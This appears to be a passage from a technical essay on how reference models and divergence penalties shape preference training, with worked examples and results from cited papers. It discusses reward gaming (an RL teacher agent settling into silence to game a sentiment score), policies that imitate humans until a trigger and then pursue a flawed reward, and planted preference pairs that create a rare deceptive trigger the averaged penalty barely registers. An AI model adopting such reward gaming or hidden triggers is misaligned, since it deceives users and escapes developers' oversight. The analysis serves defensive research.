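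Changing the supervised model changed the outcome too. When the chosen responses opposed immigration, PPO raised opposition by 0.08 in the Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, but by 0.37 in the one fine-tuned on Alpaca. DPO raised it more in the WildChat model (0.46) than in the Alpaca model (0.26). The Alpaca figures may be unreliable, since the appendix lists identical changes for Llama and Qwen, presumably by mistake. The supervised model was also both the starting point and the reference, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two roles.

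### When the reference model favours the rejected response

Many preference pairs contradict the reference model, which gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, show what DPO does with them. Define a model's margin on a pair as its log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. The DPO loss depends only on how far the policy's margin exceeds the reference model's, and the pair's influence on the next update is proportional to

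σ( −β (policy margin − reference margin) )

Suppose β = 1, the reference margin is −3 and training has raised the policy's margin from −3 to −1. The policy still favours the rejected response by 2.7 to 1, but because its margin is now 2 above the reference model's, the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction". A loss without the reference model would give the pair a weight of 0.73.

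The strength of the reference model's initial preference for the rejected response may explain some of the partial shifts in *Value Drifts* better than the paper's own explanation, that DPO's training signal is strongest where the reference model already favours the chosen response. When training starts, the policy and reference are identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5, whichever response the reference model favours. After that, a given rise in margin reduces the weight equally on every pair. But the same rise may reverse the order of two responses that started close together and leave it unchanged where the reference model strongly favoured the rejected one.

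A trained policy can still favour the rejected response, and whether this is a fault depends on how much one trusts the reference model. If the reference model's log-probability margin for the preferred response over the rejected one is −3, the true reward gap is 2 and β = 1, then the optimum of the penalized objective has a margin of −3 + 2 = −1. The policy that is optimal under the developer's chosen objective therefore still favours the rejected response.

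Reference models often assign a higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one. On UltraFeedback, Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference model already trained on preferences did this in about 45% of pairs. Some of these rejected responses may have had higher probabilities only because they were shorter, since the comparison used the probabilities of whole responses, and every extra token lowers a response's probability.

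HyPO replaces a negative reference margin with zero and leaves DPO otherwise unchanged. When both methods started from the same supervised model, the policy trained with HyPO favoured the chosen response on 60.4% of evaluation pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO. A judge preferred HyPO's responses to DPO's 55.9% of the time. The HyPO paper's main result, an average improvement of 41% over DPO, also reflects a better reference model and an added target margin. Without these two additions, HyPO kept about half of its lead on the Llama models.

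HyPO removes the prior on exactly the pairs where the prior favours the rejected response. A developer wants this when the reference model favours flattery and the rater chose the candid response. But if a careless rater chose a deceptive response, the reference model's low probability for that response was a safeguard that HyPO removes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify label noise for this reason. The adjusted margin depends on which response the rater chose, so no single reference distribution could replace it, and one can't determine the prior before seeing the labels.

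### The supervised model or a stronger one

Using the supervised model as the reference has the advantage that developers have already tested it. Training also starts from this model, so the penalty is initially zero. But any improvement requires moving away from it, which the penalty discourages.

DPO's results are sensitive to β, which sets how strongly training discourages departures from the reference model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tested two models of 7 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with its own. Mistral-7B scored 7.6 before DPO, 14.0 after DPO at β = 0.1, and 16.3 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.005 its score fell to 12.4, and the other model, Tulu-2-7B, broke down altogether.

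They then kept the starting model and replaced only the reference model with a more capable one. The table shows the best AlpacaEval 2 score across values of β.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

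Llama-3-70B-Instruct was by far the strongest of these models, with a score of 34.4, but it was a worse reference for Mistral-7B than Mistral-7B itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference model has to resemble the model in training. Mistral-7B shares a base model with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and Tulu-2-7B descends from Llama 2. Four combinations are too few to make their explanation much more than a plausible guess.

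The best β also changed, from 0.01 or 0.02 when the model was its own reference to 1.0 with the best outside reference. A developer who switches references therefore has to tune β again. The larger value makes sense for a prior with a better centre, since the trained model's score of 20.25 is close to the reference model's 20.55.

Regularizing toward an outside reference model favours its values as well as its abilities. If the reference is more capable but also more deceptive, the regularizer penalizes deception less. A developer could also choose a reference for its character, for instance by training one to imitate a trusted person. These benchmark scores would not reveal a change in values, because they measure how well a model follows instructions.

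The preference data can also supply a reference. In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) penalize divergence from the "winning policy", the unknown distribution that produced the chosen responses. They also lower the reward of responses typical of the rejected ones. They can't compute the chosen or rejected distribution, but the loss depends only on the ratio between the two, which they estimate by training a classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. On AlpacaEval 2, with length taken into account, their basic method scored 40.0 against DPO's 39.0 for one Llama-3 model, and 12.9 against DPO's 15.1 for a Mistral model.

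Combining the two terms gives an optimum proportional to (winning / losing) × exp(reward / β), so the ratio acts as the prior over responses. This prior is strange because it can favour a rare response over a common one. A response that makes up 0.1% of the chosen responses and 0.001% of the rejected ones has a ratio of 100, while one that makes up half of each has a ratio of 1. Responses are no longer penalized for being rare under a trusted model. The prior also comes from the same pairs as the evidence, so a systematic error in the labels affects both.

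### Several reference models

A developer who has two trusted models with different faults can penalize divergence from both. With weights α₁ and α₂ that add up to one, the penalty is

α₁ KL(π ‖ π₁) + α₂ KL(π ‖ π₂)

Earlier work had optimized only an approximation to this objective. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. Writing out the logarithms turns the penalty into

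Σ π log π − Σ π log( π₁^α₁ × π₂^α₂ )

This is the KL divergence from the policy to a single combined reference, plus a constant. The combined reference is the weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. The prior over responses then works as before, with this combination in place of π_ref.

If the penalty uses KL divergence in the other direction, from the references to the policy, the combined reference is the ordinary weighted average. The two combined references can differ a good deal. Suppose a second model rarely flatters and almost never deceives, and both models have equal weight.

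| Reply | First model | Second model | Geometric mean, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.673 | 0.600 |
| Candid | 0.09 | 0.6999 | 0.325 | 0.395 |
| Deceptive | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.0051 |

With the average, deception is at least half as likely as under the first model, however good the second one is. With the geometric mean, it is about an eighth as likely, because a low probability from either model greatly lowers the combined probability, and a zero from either makes it zero. The geometric mean therefore suits a developer who wants to exclude the faults of each model, and the average suits one who wants to keep the abilities of both. The geometric mean can also suppress good behaviour. If only one of the models readily admits mistakes, such admissions become rare.

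No policy can match two different models at once, so every policy has a penalty above zero. In this example, the lowest possible penalty under the standard KL is 0.26 nats. This is the constant from the derivation. It doesn't affect which policy is optimal, but it raises the KL values that a developer sees in the logs.

### A reference that moves during training

Some methods replace the reference with a more recent copy of the policy during training. Yuan and colleagues tested one of these, Gorbatovski and colleagues' trust-region DPO (TR-DPO). It outscored ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their settings, for example by 31.8 to 24.3 for a Llama-3 model. Yuan and colleagues also cite findings that updating the reference reduces over-optimization, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward.

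For the prior, moving the reference has a drawback that a short calculation makes plain. Train to the optimum, make the result the new reference, and train to the optimum again with the same reward:

π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β), and π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β) = π_ref exp(2r/β)

Running k rounds at β is equivalent to running one round at β/k. In the business-plan example, where β stays at 1 in the configuration file throughout, one round gives 6% deception, two rounds give 26% and four give 84%.

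When the reference is updated between rounds, the penalty limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the original model. The first round moves the policy 0.12 nats from its reference and the second moves it 0.28 nats from the updated one, but the final policy is 0.92 nats from the original. Real training rarely reaches the optimum in each round, so the policy may move away from the original more slowly than this. A developer who updates the reference should still keep the original, tested model and measure the divergence from it.

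### No reference model

Dropping the reference model saves memory and removes the problem of choosing one, but it doesn't remove the prior. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that chooses between two actions, the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. If the chosen and rejected actions are drawn independently from this same distribution, the labels carry no information. In 82% of pairs the two actions are identical, so the pair has no effect on training. In 9% the first action is chosen over the second (0.9 × 0.1), and in another 9% the second over the first.

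Without a reference, the loss on these pairs is smallest when the policy's margin between the two actions is zero. Training therefore moves the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, although nothing in the data justifies the change. With the original model as the reference, the loss is smallest when the policy's margin equals the reference model's, so the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. Choi and colleagues note that, for actions of equal length, leaving out the reference is equivalent to using a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability.

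Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the objective. They prove that the DPO loss without its reference terms corresponds to maximizing expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The KL divergence from a policy to a uniform distribution over n responses is log n minus the entropy, so rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalizing divergence from the uniform distribution.

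A uniform prior is a poor choice for values because it ignores what the supervised model has learned about which responses are normal. If each of the three kinds of reply about business plans were a single response, a uniform reference at β = 0.5 would give 87% deception, 12% candour and 2% flattery, compared with 26% deception under the original reference.

In practice, training still starts from the supervised model and stops long before the policy reaches such an optimum, so the results are mixed. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference from DPO and changed nothing else, Mistral-7B's best score fell from 16.3 to 12.8, and the average length of its responses grew from 359 to 745. An entropy bonus may encourage this, since there are far more long responses than short ones. But SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings that Yuan and colleagues tested, and in all four that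 Jang and colleagues report.

SimPO differs from plain reference-free training by averaging over tokens and requiring a margin. Most other successful reference-free methods also add something to replace the reference, and several add an imitation loss on the chosen responses. Choi and colleagues similarly train their small model to imitate a larger teacher, which they expect to counteract the flattening. When they also tried the teacher as an explicit reference in the preference loss, the results got worse. With an imitation loss, the free values come from whoever wrote the imitated responses, so a developer should examine those responses as carefully as a reference model.

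## Penalizing change in whole responses

The standard KL penalty compares whole responses, and by the chain rule it equals the sum of the divergences at each token. A policy can therefore differ from the reference model mainly at a few tokens. If its first few words put the text into an unusual mode, the reference model would continue in that mode too, and the rest of the response adds almost nothing to the penalty.

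### A switch costs the same at any length

If a model always adopts a persona found in 1% of the reference model's replies, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 4.6 nats, however long the replies are. This is because any reply is at least a hundredth as likely under the reference model as under the persona.

Most of that penalty comes early. Suppose the persona uses a pet phrase at half of its opportunities, while in ordinary replies the phrase appears at one in 200. The table shows a reply in which the policy uses the phrase at three opportunities in a row.

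| Use of the phrase | Policy's probability | Reference model's probability | Log-ratio, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.010 | 3.92 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.68 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.01 |

After one use of the persona, the reference model assigns about equal probability to the persona and an ordinary reply. After two, it assigns the persona a probability of 99%, so its predictions are nearly the same as the policy's.

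Some base models can already refuse harmful requests before any safety training, and five opening words are enough to make them do it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two such models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B produced harmful replies to 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When every reply was forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

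Qi and colleagues also compared safety-trained models with their base models token by token and found a much higher KL divergence at the first few tokens than later. They measured this on harmful answers written by another model, which a safety-trained model would rarely write itself. Their result therefore shows that safety training left largely unchanged how the model continues once a harmful answer has begun. A policy that nearly always opens with a refusal gets almost no reward or penalty for what it would write after a different opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the base model already continues a refusal once it has started, so the later tokens contribute little to the gradient and training mainly changes the first few.

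Reinforcement learning can concentrate its changes at a few token positions even without a KL penalty, so this pattern doesn't prove that a penalty caused it. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On text written by the trained models, next-token distributions were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions for a method with no KL penalty and at more than 98% for another method. The average change was largest near the start of a response. The few changed positions mattered a great deal, since inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's text gradually recovered the accuracy gained in training.

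### A theorem about imitators

People often regularize toward a model because it imitates humans, whom they trust not to do certain things. But a small divergence from an imitator doesn't imply a small divergence from the people it imitates. Suppose a person never lies, and the imitator, with limited evidence, gives lying a probability of 1%. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is good by the usual measure. A policy that always lies has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person.

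*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this gap persists even for an ideal imitator. The imitator is Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian predictor that considers every computable account of how the person chooses actions. An account whose program is n bits long has a prior weight of 2^−n, so simpler accounts start with more weight. The proof assumes that the reward is flawed, so that a policy with near-maximum reward would behave badly.

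1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions. Write a second program that copies it until some event E happens for the first time, and from then on searches for a policy with near-maximal reward and follows that.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the reward, the event and a target for the search, plus a fixed amount of code to run it.
3. The second program's prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the first's.
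4. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of data can separate them, so their ratio stays where the prior put it.
5. The same holds for every program in the imitator. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight predicts that the person will start maximizing the flawed reward.
6. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it, which limits the divergence between them to Δ bits.

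A bit is 0.69 nats, so the bound in the last step is 0.69Δ nats. The published theorem divides Δ by log 2, but the proof supports multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, the published bound is 1.44Δ nats, which is still true but about twice as large as necessary.

The amount of human data doesn't appear in the bound. More data can only help by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Such an event can be just the arrival of a particular time step, and some future step always has a short description, such as the trillionth. A policy can imitate people until then without using any of its KL budget, and use all of it afterwards.

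A model that only imitates rarely acts on these possibilities, because each has low probability, but reinforcement learning searches for them. The argument is therefore compatible with *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), which rejects several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would be an extinction risk.

The theorem shows that a bad policy exists within the budget, not that training would find it. It also applies to one unbroken history. A chat model that starts each conversation with an empty context has to make the switch, and incur the penalty, every time. An agent that works for weeks in one context is closer to the theorem's setting.

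The size of Δ matters too. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary program text. No program that includes a search for good policies is that short, so the bound is not a reason to worry about a 20-nat budget. The concern is with long-lived agents whose permitted divergence adds up to hundreds or thousands of nats. Experiments are needed to determine whether small budgets permit smaller kinds of bad behaviour.

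### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with no preference training, played the student and also served as the reference model. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

They first tried a constant penalty per token but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning anything. They then built a policy network with a hard limit on the KL divergence over a whole episode, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

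The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scores as neutral, at 0.5. Empty messages also let more replies fit into an episode. The 20-nat agent used much of its budget early to establish mutual silence, and maintaining it used little after that. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in still more replies, which again used budget only once. The 10-nat agent used almost all of its budget on the same strategy but could maintain silence only part of the time.

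GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent with the larger budget, counting the base model as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

If an agent always does something that the reference model does once in 22,000 episodes, its KL divergence from that model is 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the training data than from the reference model that imitates them, as the theorem would lead us to expect. But this is only a plausible guess,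 because nobody counted such conversations.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the proof, the bad policy is simple because "maximize the reward" has a short description. The authors note that silence is simple for a different reason. They did observe reinforcement learning selecting a simple behaviour that the reference model would continue once it had begun. However, they tested only one reference model and one reward, and discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because that agent had learned too little.

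### Total and per-token budgets

Cohen and colleagues retrained their agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. The 10-nat agents were silent for about the same fraction of the time as before, and the 20-nat agents for a larger fraction, even though each token got a smaller share of the budget. The switch happens near the start of an episode, so lengthening the episode mostly adds text after the switch.

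A low KL per token is therefore weak evidence that a policy is close to its reference. The 10-nat agents averaged at most 0.039 nats per token over 256 tokens, and the same behaviour would have averaged half that in the longer episodes.

A per-token limit has the opposite problem, because the total it allows grows with the response's length. An average of 0.039 nats over 2,560 tokens permits 100 nats, enough for a policy to make several more switches, or one switch into a far less likely mode. Penalties that average log-ratios over a response, like the one in *Beyond Pairs*, have the same problem. Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to think in terms of the total.

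In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter suggests penalizing text that looks abnormal at any scale, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. A summary such as "the teacher never spoke" might be far less probable than the token-level total implies. The commenter says that penalizing divergence from actual human behavior would cover every scale automatically, and that the summary idea still needs testing.

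### When the imitator is too confident

The theorem depends on an imitator that stays uncertain in new situations, but neural networks can become too certain in them. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate expert movements with simulated robots. Each network predicted an average action and a variance around it. The variance should have grown away from the demonstrations, but it shrank towards zero.

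For two bell curves of equal width σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Moving an action by 0.1 therefore adds 0.5 nats to the penalty if σ is 0.1, and 50 nats if σ is 0.01. With a small σ, the penalty kept the trained policy close to the imitator's poor guesses in situations the expert had never demonstrated. On a door-opening task, Rudner and colleagues gave several reference policies the same average actions and changed only their variances. The trained policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the variances came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, and at most 20% of the time when they came from neural networks.

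A KL penalty can thus be too weak or too strong in unfamiliar situations, depending on how the reference model spreads its probability there. Robot movements are very different from text, and the Mixtral experiment suggests that the penalty is too weak for at least one language model. A developer can check a particular case by sampling the reference model on unfamiliar prompts.

### An imitator that asks for help

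As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference. The new reference comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) and replaces the Bayesian average over accounts of the person with a minimum. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible accounts and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

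Suppose two equally plausible accounts describe how a person replies about business plans.

| Reply | First account | Second account | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.85 |
| Candid | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Deceptive | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.06 |

The penalty for a policy that always deceives is 5.3 nats when regularizing toward the average, but infinite when regularizing toward the minimum, because in one plausible account the person never deceives. Switching from the average to the minimum raises the penalty for always being candid only slightly, from 2.1 nats to 2.4.

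The guarantee holds because, if the true account is in the set, the minimum never exceeds the person's true probability for any action. A policy's KL divergence from this cautious reference is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a policy that stays within a KL budget relative to the reference also stays within that budget relative to the person. The true account stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight and α is a threshold the developer sets. A smaller α admits more accounts, which makes the imitator safer but also makes it ask more often.

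Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubed request probabilities is finite, so requests for help become rarer over time. For a language model with 32,000 possible tokens, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the upper bound on this sum is enormous, at about 8 × 10²³. Actual behaviour can be much better than this worst case. In a toy problem, an imitator with half a million possible accounts learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. It asked for help about 487 times on average, for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit in 20 runs.

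Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for language models, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. The guarantee also requires the true account to be among those considered, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many contexts. Choosing α requires an estimate of w. Separately trained networks could stand in for the set of accounts, but Rudner and colleagues found that such ensembles were also too confident away from the data, and agreement on a wrong answer would not trigger a request for help.

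A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objects that the remedy works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Rewards may still cover such tasks, since people can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to imagine taking the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that any penalty against inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman ability, and they claim only that their approach offers a route to "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe.

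### Which prompts the penalty counts

A response-level penalty is also an average over prompts, so the choice of prompts can change which policy the prior favours. The penalty for making every reply about business plans candid is 2.41 nats. Suppose the penalty for candour is the same on every other kind of prompt, and 5% of prompts are political. The table compares a policy that becomes candid only about politics with one that becomes candid everywhere.

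| Prompts on which the penalty is computed | Candid about politics only | Candid everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 0.12 nats | 2.41 nats |
| Political prompts only | 2.41 nats | 2.41 nats |

If all the preference pairs are political, both policies fit them equally well. With λ = 1, a penalty on all prompts favours the narrow policy by about 10 to 1. A penalty on political prompts alone favours neither, so the outcome depends on how the network generalizes.

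The standard objective uses the prompts in the training dataset, so a narrow dataset gives the result in the second row of the table even if no one chose it. The penalty then doesn't discourage candour from spreading to medical questions, or a bad habit from spreading. A developer who wants a change to stay narrow should add general prompts to the penalty, which needs no new labels. A developer who wants the change to spread can leave those prompts out, but the objective will favour the broader policy only if the dataset includes preference pairs from other subjects.

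A reported KL value also depends on the prompts used to measure it. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, compares one trained model with its base model on two sets of prompts. The divergence is high throughout the response on safety prompts and very low on general ones. Either figure alone would be a misleading measure of how much the model had changed.

### Rare triggers

As in the earlier example of a dangerous response, always deceiving on a trigger found in one prompt in 10,000 adds less than 0.0005 nats to the average penalty. If a developer computes the penalty on batches of 512 prompts, only about 5% of batches would contain the trigger.

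A prompt's rarity alone doesn't make deception optimal. The penalized objective trades off reward against divergence separately on each prompt and weights both by how often the prompt occurs, so the frequency cancels out. Deception can become optimal when a prompt is more common in the preference data than among the prompts used for the penalty.

For example, suppose 3 of 300 preference pairs contain the trigger and reward deception, perhaps because someone planted them. Fitting those pairs can lower the average loss by at most 0.0069. With a coefficient of c = 0.2 and the penalty computed on the same 300 prompts, making deception certain adds 0.0092, which outweighs that reduction. With the penalty computed on general prompts, where the trigger is a hundred times rarer, it adds only 0.00009. The general prompts that keep candour from spreading therefore dilute the penalty on a planted trigger.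 Computing a separate penalty on each set of prompts and adding the two avoids this dilution.

It also helps to look at the largest divergences on single prompts as well as the average. Cohen and colleagues define their budget by the worst case over everything the agent might observe, so a rare trigger would count in full. In practice, evaluators can take the maximum only over the prompts they have, which are unlikely to include a planted trigger.

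*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a safeguard that applies when a response is generated, without changing training. The method draws a response from one of several models at random and accepts it with a probability that depends on the lowest probabilities the models assign to it. After R rejections, it gives no answer. On every prompt, including untested ones, the chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the s safest models, where the developer chooses s.

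Suppose one of three models has learned to deceive when the trigger appears, and the other two do so once in 10,000 times. Choosing a model at random would produce a deceptive response a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 10 would produce one at most once in 1,000 times. The method needs models that don't share the flaw, so using three models trained on the same planted pairs would not protect against it. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may have very little overlap in their likely responses, in which case the method would often refuse to answer.

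### Conduct that stays expensive

This regularizer penalizes latent personas and rare triggers only lightly. It heavily penalizes changes that the reference model wouldn't continue on its own, even when much of the new behaviour is already in the text. If a policy differs from the reference by 0.05 nats at every token, the penalty for a 400-token response is 20 nats, which equals the entire budget of the more silent teacher. If a refusal opens 10% of the reference model's replies, the penalty for making it certain is 2.3 nats.

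Some of the better ways of making a model safe incur a large penalty because they change the whole response. The sustained divergence in *SAVeR²* comes from trying to make safety part of the model's reasoning instead of its first few words. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding whether to answer, which removes the single opening that attackers exploit. Because the base model starts answering at once, the two distributions differ sharply at the first token and stay different throughout. A strong penalty for diverging from the base model would favour a quick refusal over an assessment, even if the preference pairs supported both equally.

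The penalty depends on the reference model, though. *ShallowDefend* also compares the safety-trained model with an unaligned one that already delays its answer in the same way. Relative to that model, the divergence builds up during the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. A developer who wants careful assessment can therefore teach the format by supervised fine-tuning first and use the result as the reference. If the fine-tuned model assesses requests in 20% of its replies, making it always do so adds only 1.6 nats of divergence.

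## Choosing the measure of divergence

The standard penalty measures change by the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model. Using another measure gives a different prior, even with the same reference model and the same whole responses. Some mainly penalize making a rare response common, while others mainly penalize dropping a response that the reference model gives.

### Four measures of the same change

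Let z be the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability, π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to z for every response and averages the results under the reference model. Different choices of f give different divergences.

| Divergence | f(z) | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (the standard penalty) | z log z | Σ π log(π / π_ref) |
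| Forward KL | −log z | Σ π_ref log(π_ref / π) |
| Chi-squared | (z − 1)² | Σ (π − π_ref)² / π_ref |
| Total variation | half the size of z − 1 | half the sum of the absolute differences between π and π_ref |

The next table applies them to the replies about business plans. The reference model's replies are flattering 90% of the time, candid 9% and deceptive 1%. In each row, the other replies keep the same proportions relative to each other.

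| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid replies rise from 9% to 50% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 2.05 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive replies rise from 1% to 100% | 4.61 | infinite | 99 | 0.99 |
| Candid replies fall from 9% to zero | 0.09 | infinite | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The columns have different units, so values can only be compared within a column. The penalty for making deception certain is 8 times the penalty for the rise in candour under reverse KL, and 48 times under chi-squared. Chi-squared therefore protects much more strongly against amplifying rare responses. Neither divergence does much to stop the policy from dropping candid replies.

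Forward KL penalises the removal of existing responses. It is infinite in the second row because the flattering and candid replies disappear, not because deception was rare. If deceptive replies rise only to 50%, the forward KL is 0.64, not much more than the 0.39 for candour. Total variation measures how much probability has moved, so it gives no special weight to rare responses or to existing ones.

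### The optimal policy under each measure

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a general rule for finding the optimum. For every response that keeps some probability, the reward equals β f′(z) plus a constant, where f′ is the derivative of f. Solving for z gives the shape of the optimal policy:

- Under reverse KL, z grows exponentially with the reward.
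- Under forward KL, z = β / (c − reward), as *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also finds. The constant c lies above the highest reward, and z becomes very large for rewards close to it.
- Under chi-squared, z is a straight line in the reward, cut off at zero.

Total variation is not differentiable everywhere, but its optimum is easy to find directly. Moving probability from one response to a better one improves the objective if the reward gap exceeds β, and in that case it is best to move all of it.

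The table below compares the shapes fairly by setting each coefficient so that flattery falls to 43%, as it did under reverse KL at β = 0.5. The rewards are still 0 for flattery, 1 for candour and 2 for deception.

| Penalty | Coefficient | Flattering | Candid | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.50 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| Forward KL | 0.96 | 43% | 8% | 49% |
| Chi-squared | 0.10 | 43% | 47% | 10% |

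Forward KL keeps every reply's probability above zero but lets the rare reply with the highest reward reach almost 50%. Under chi-squared, most of the probability taken from flattery goes to candour. Lowering the chi-squared coefficient to 0.055 eliminates flattery and gives 82% candour and 18% deception, whereas no coefficient on reverse KL brought candour above 32%. Total variation never raises candour above its original 9%, because any probability taken from flattery goes to deception.

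### Responses the data barely cover

Huang and colleagues recommend chi-squared because the fitted reward is least reliable for responses the reference model rarely gives. Preference pairs usually consist of responses sampled from that model, so the data contain little evidence about the rare ones.

Huang and colleagues give an example with a single prompt and four possible responses. The reference model gives a decent response half the time, an excellent one 0.5% of the time, a worthless one 0.5% of the time, and a bad one otherwise. In a dataset of 100 pairs, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears, and training may then score the worthless one as if it were the excellent one. If it does, DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 gives the worthless response about 60% of the time, even though no rater saw it. A larger β reduces this error but also limits improvements that the data support.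 In a more elaborate example, they show that no value of β works well for DPO.

Chi-squared fits this problem because it limits how far errors in the reward can spread. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average error under the policy ≤ √(1 + chi-squared) × root-mean-square error under the reference model

The data keep the last factor small, and the chi-squared penalty does the same for the other. Reverse KL gives no such bound, because the KL divergence can be small even when the chi-squared divergence is very large.

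Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces DPO's implicit reward, β log z, with β(z + log z), and clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. The new reward corresponds to penalizing reverse KL plus half of chi-squared as defined above. The penalty includes KL because the optimum under chi-squared alone can give some responses zero probability, and the formula for the implicit reward then fails.

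In the example with the worthless response, χPO at the same β produces that response only about 3% of the time and the decent one 93%. For any rewards between 0 and 1, with β = 0.1, the optimal policy under KL alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. Adding the chi-squared term lowers that limit to around 11, up to a constant factor.

The added term limits increases in a response's probability but not decreases. If the rejected response's probability doesn't change, predicting a choice with 90% confidence at β = 0.1 requires DPO to make the chosen response 3.5 billion times as likely, while χPO has to make it only about 20 times as likely. But χPO can also reach that confidence by making the rejected response extremely unlikely, because log z dominates when z is small. The prior therefore penalizes promoting a response much more than suppressing one.

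Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, χPO's policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C / n), where n is the number of pairs and C is one plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. C is 11 for a policy that is always candid and 100 for one that always deceives, so the same guarantee against the deceptive policy takes about nine times as much data. The known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy the network can represent.

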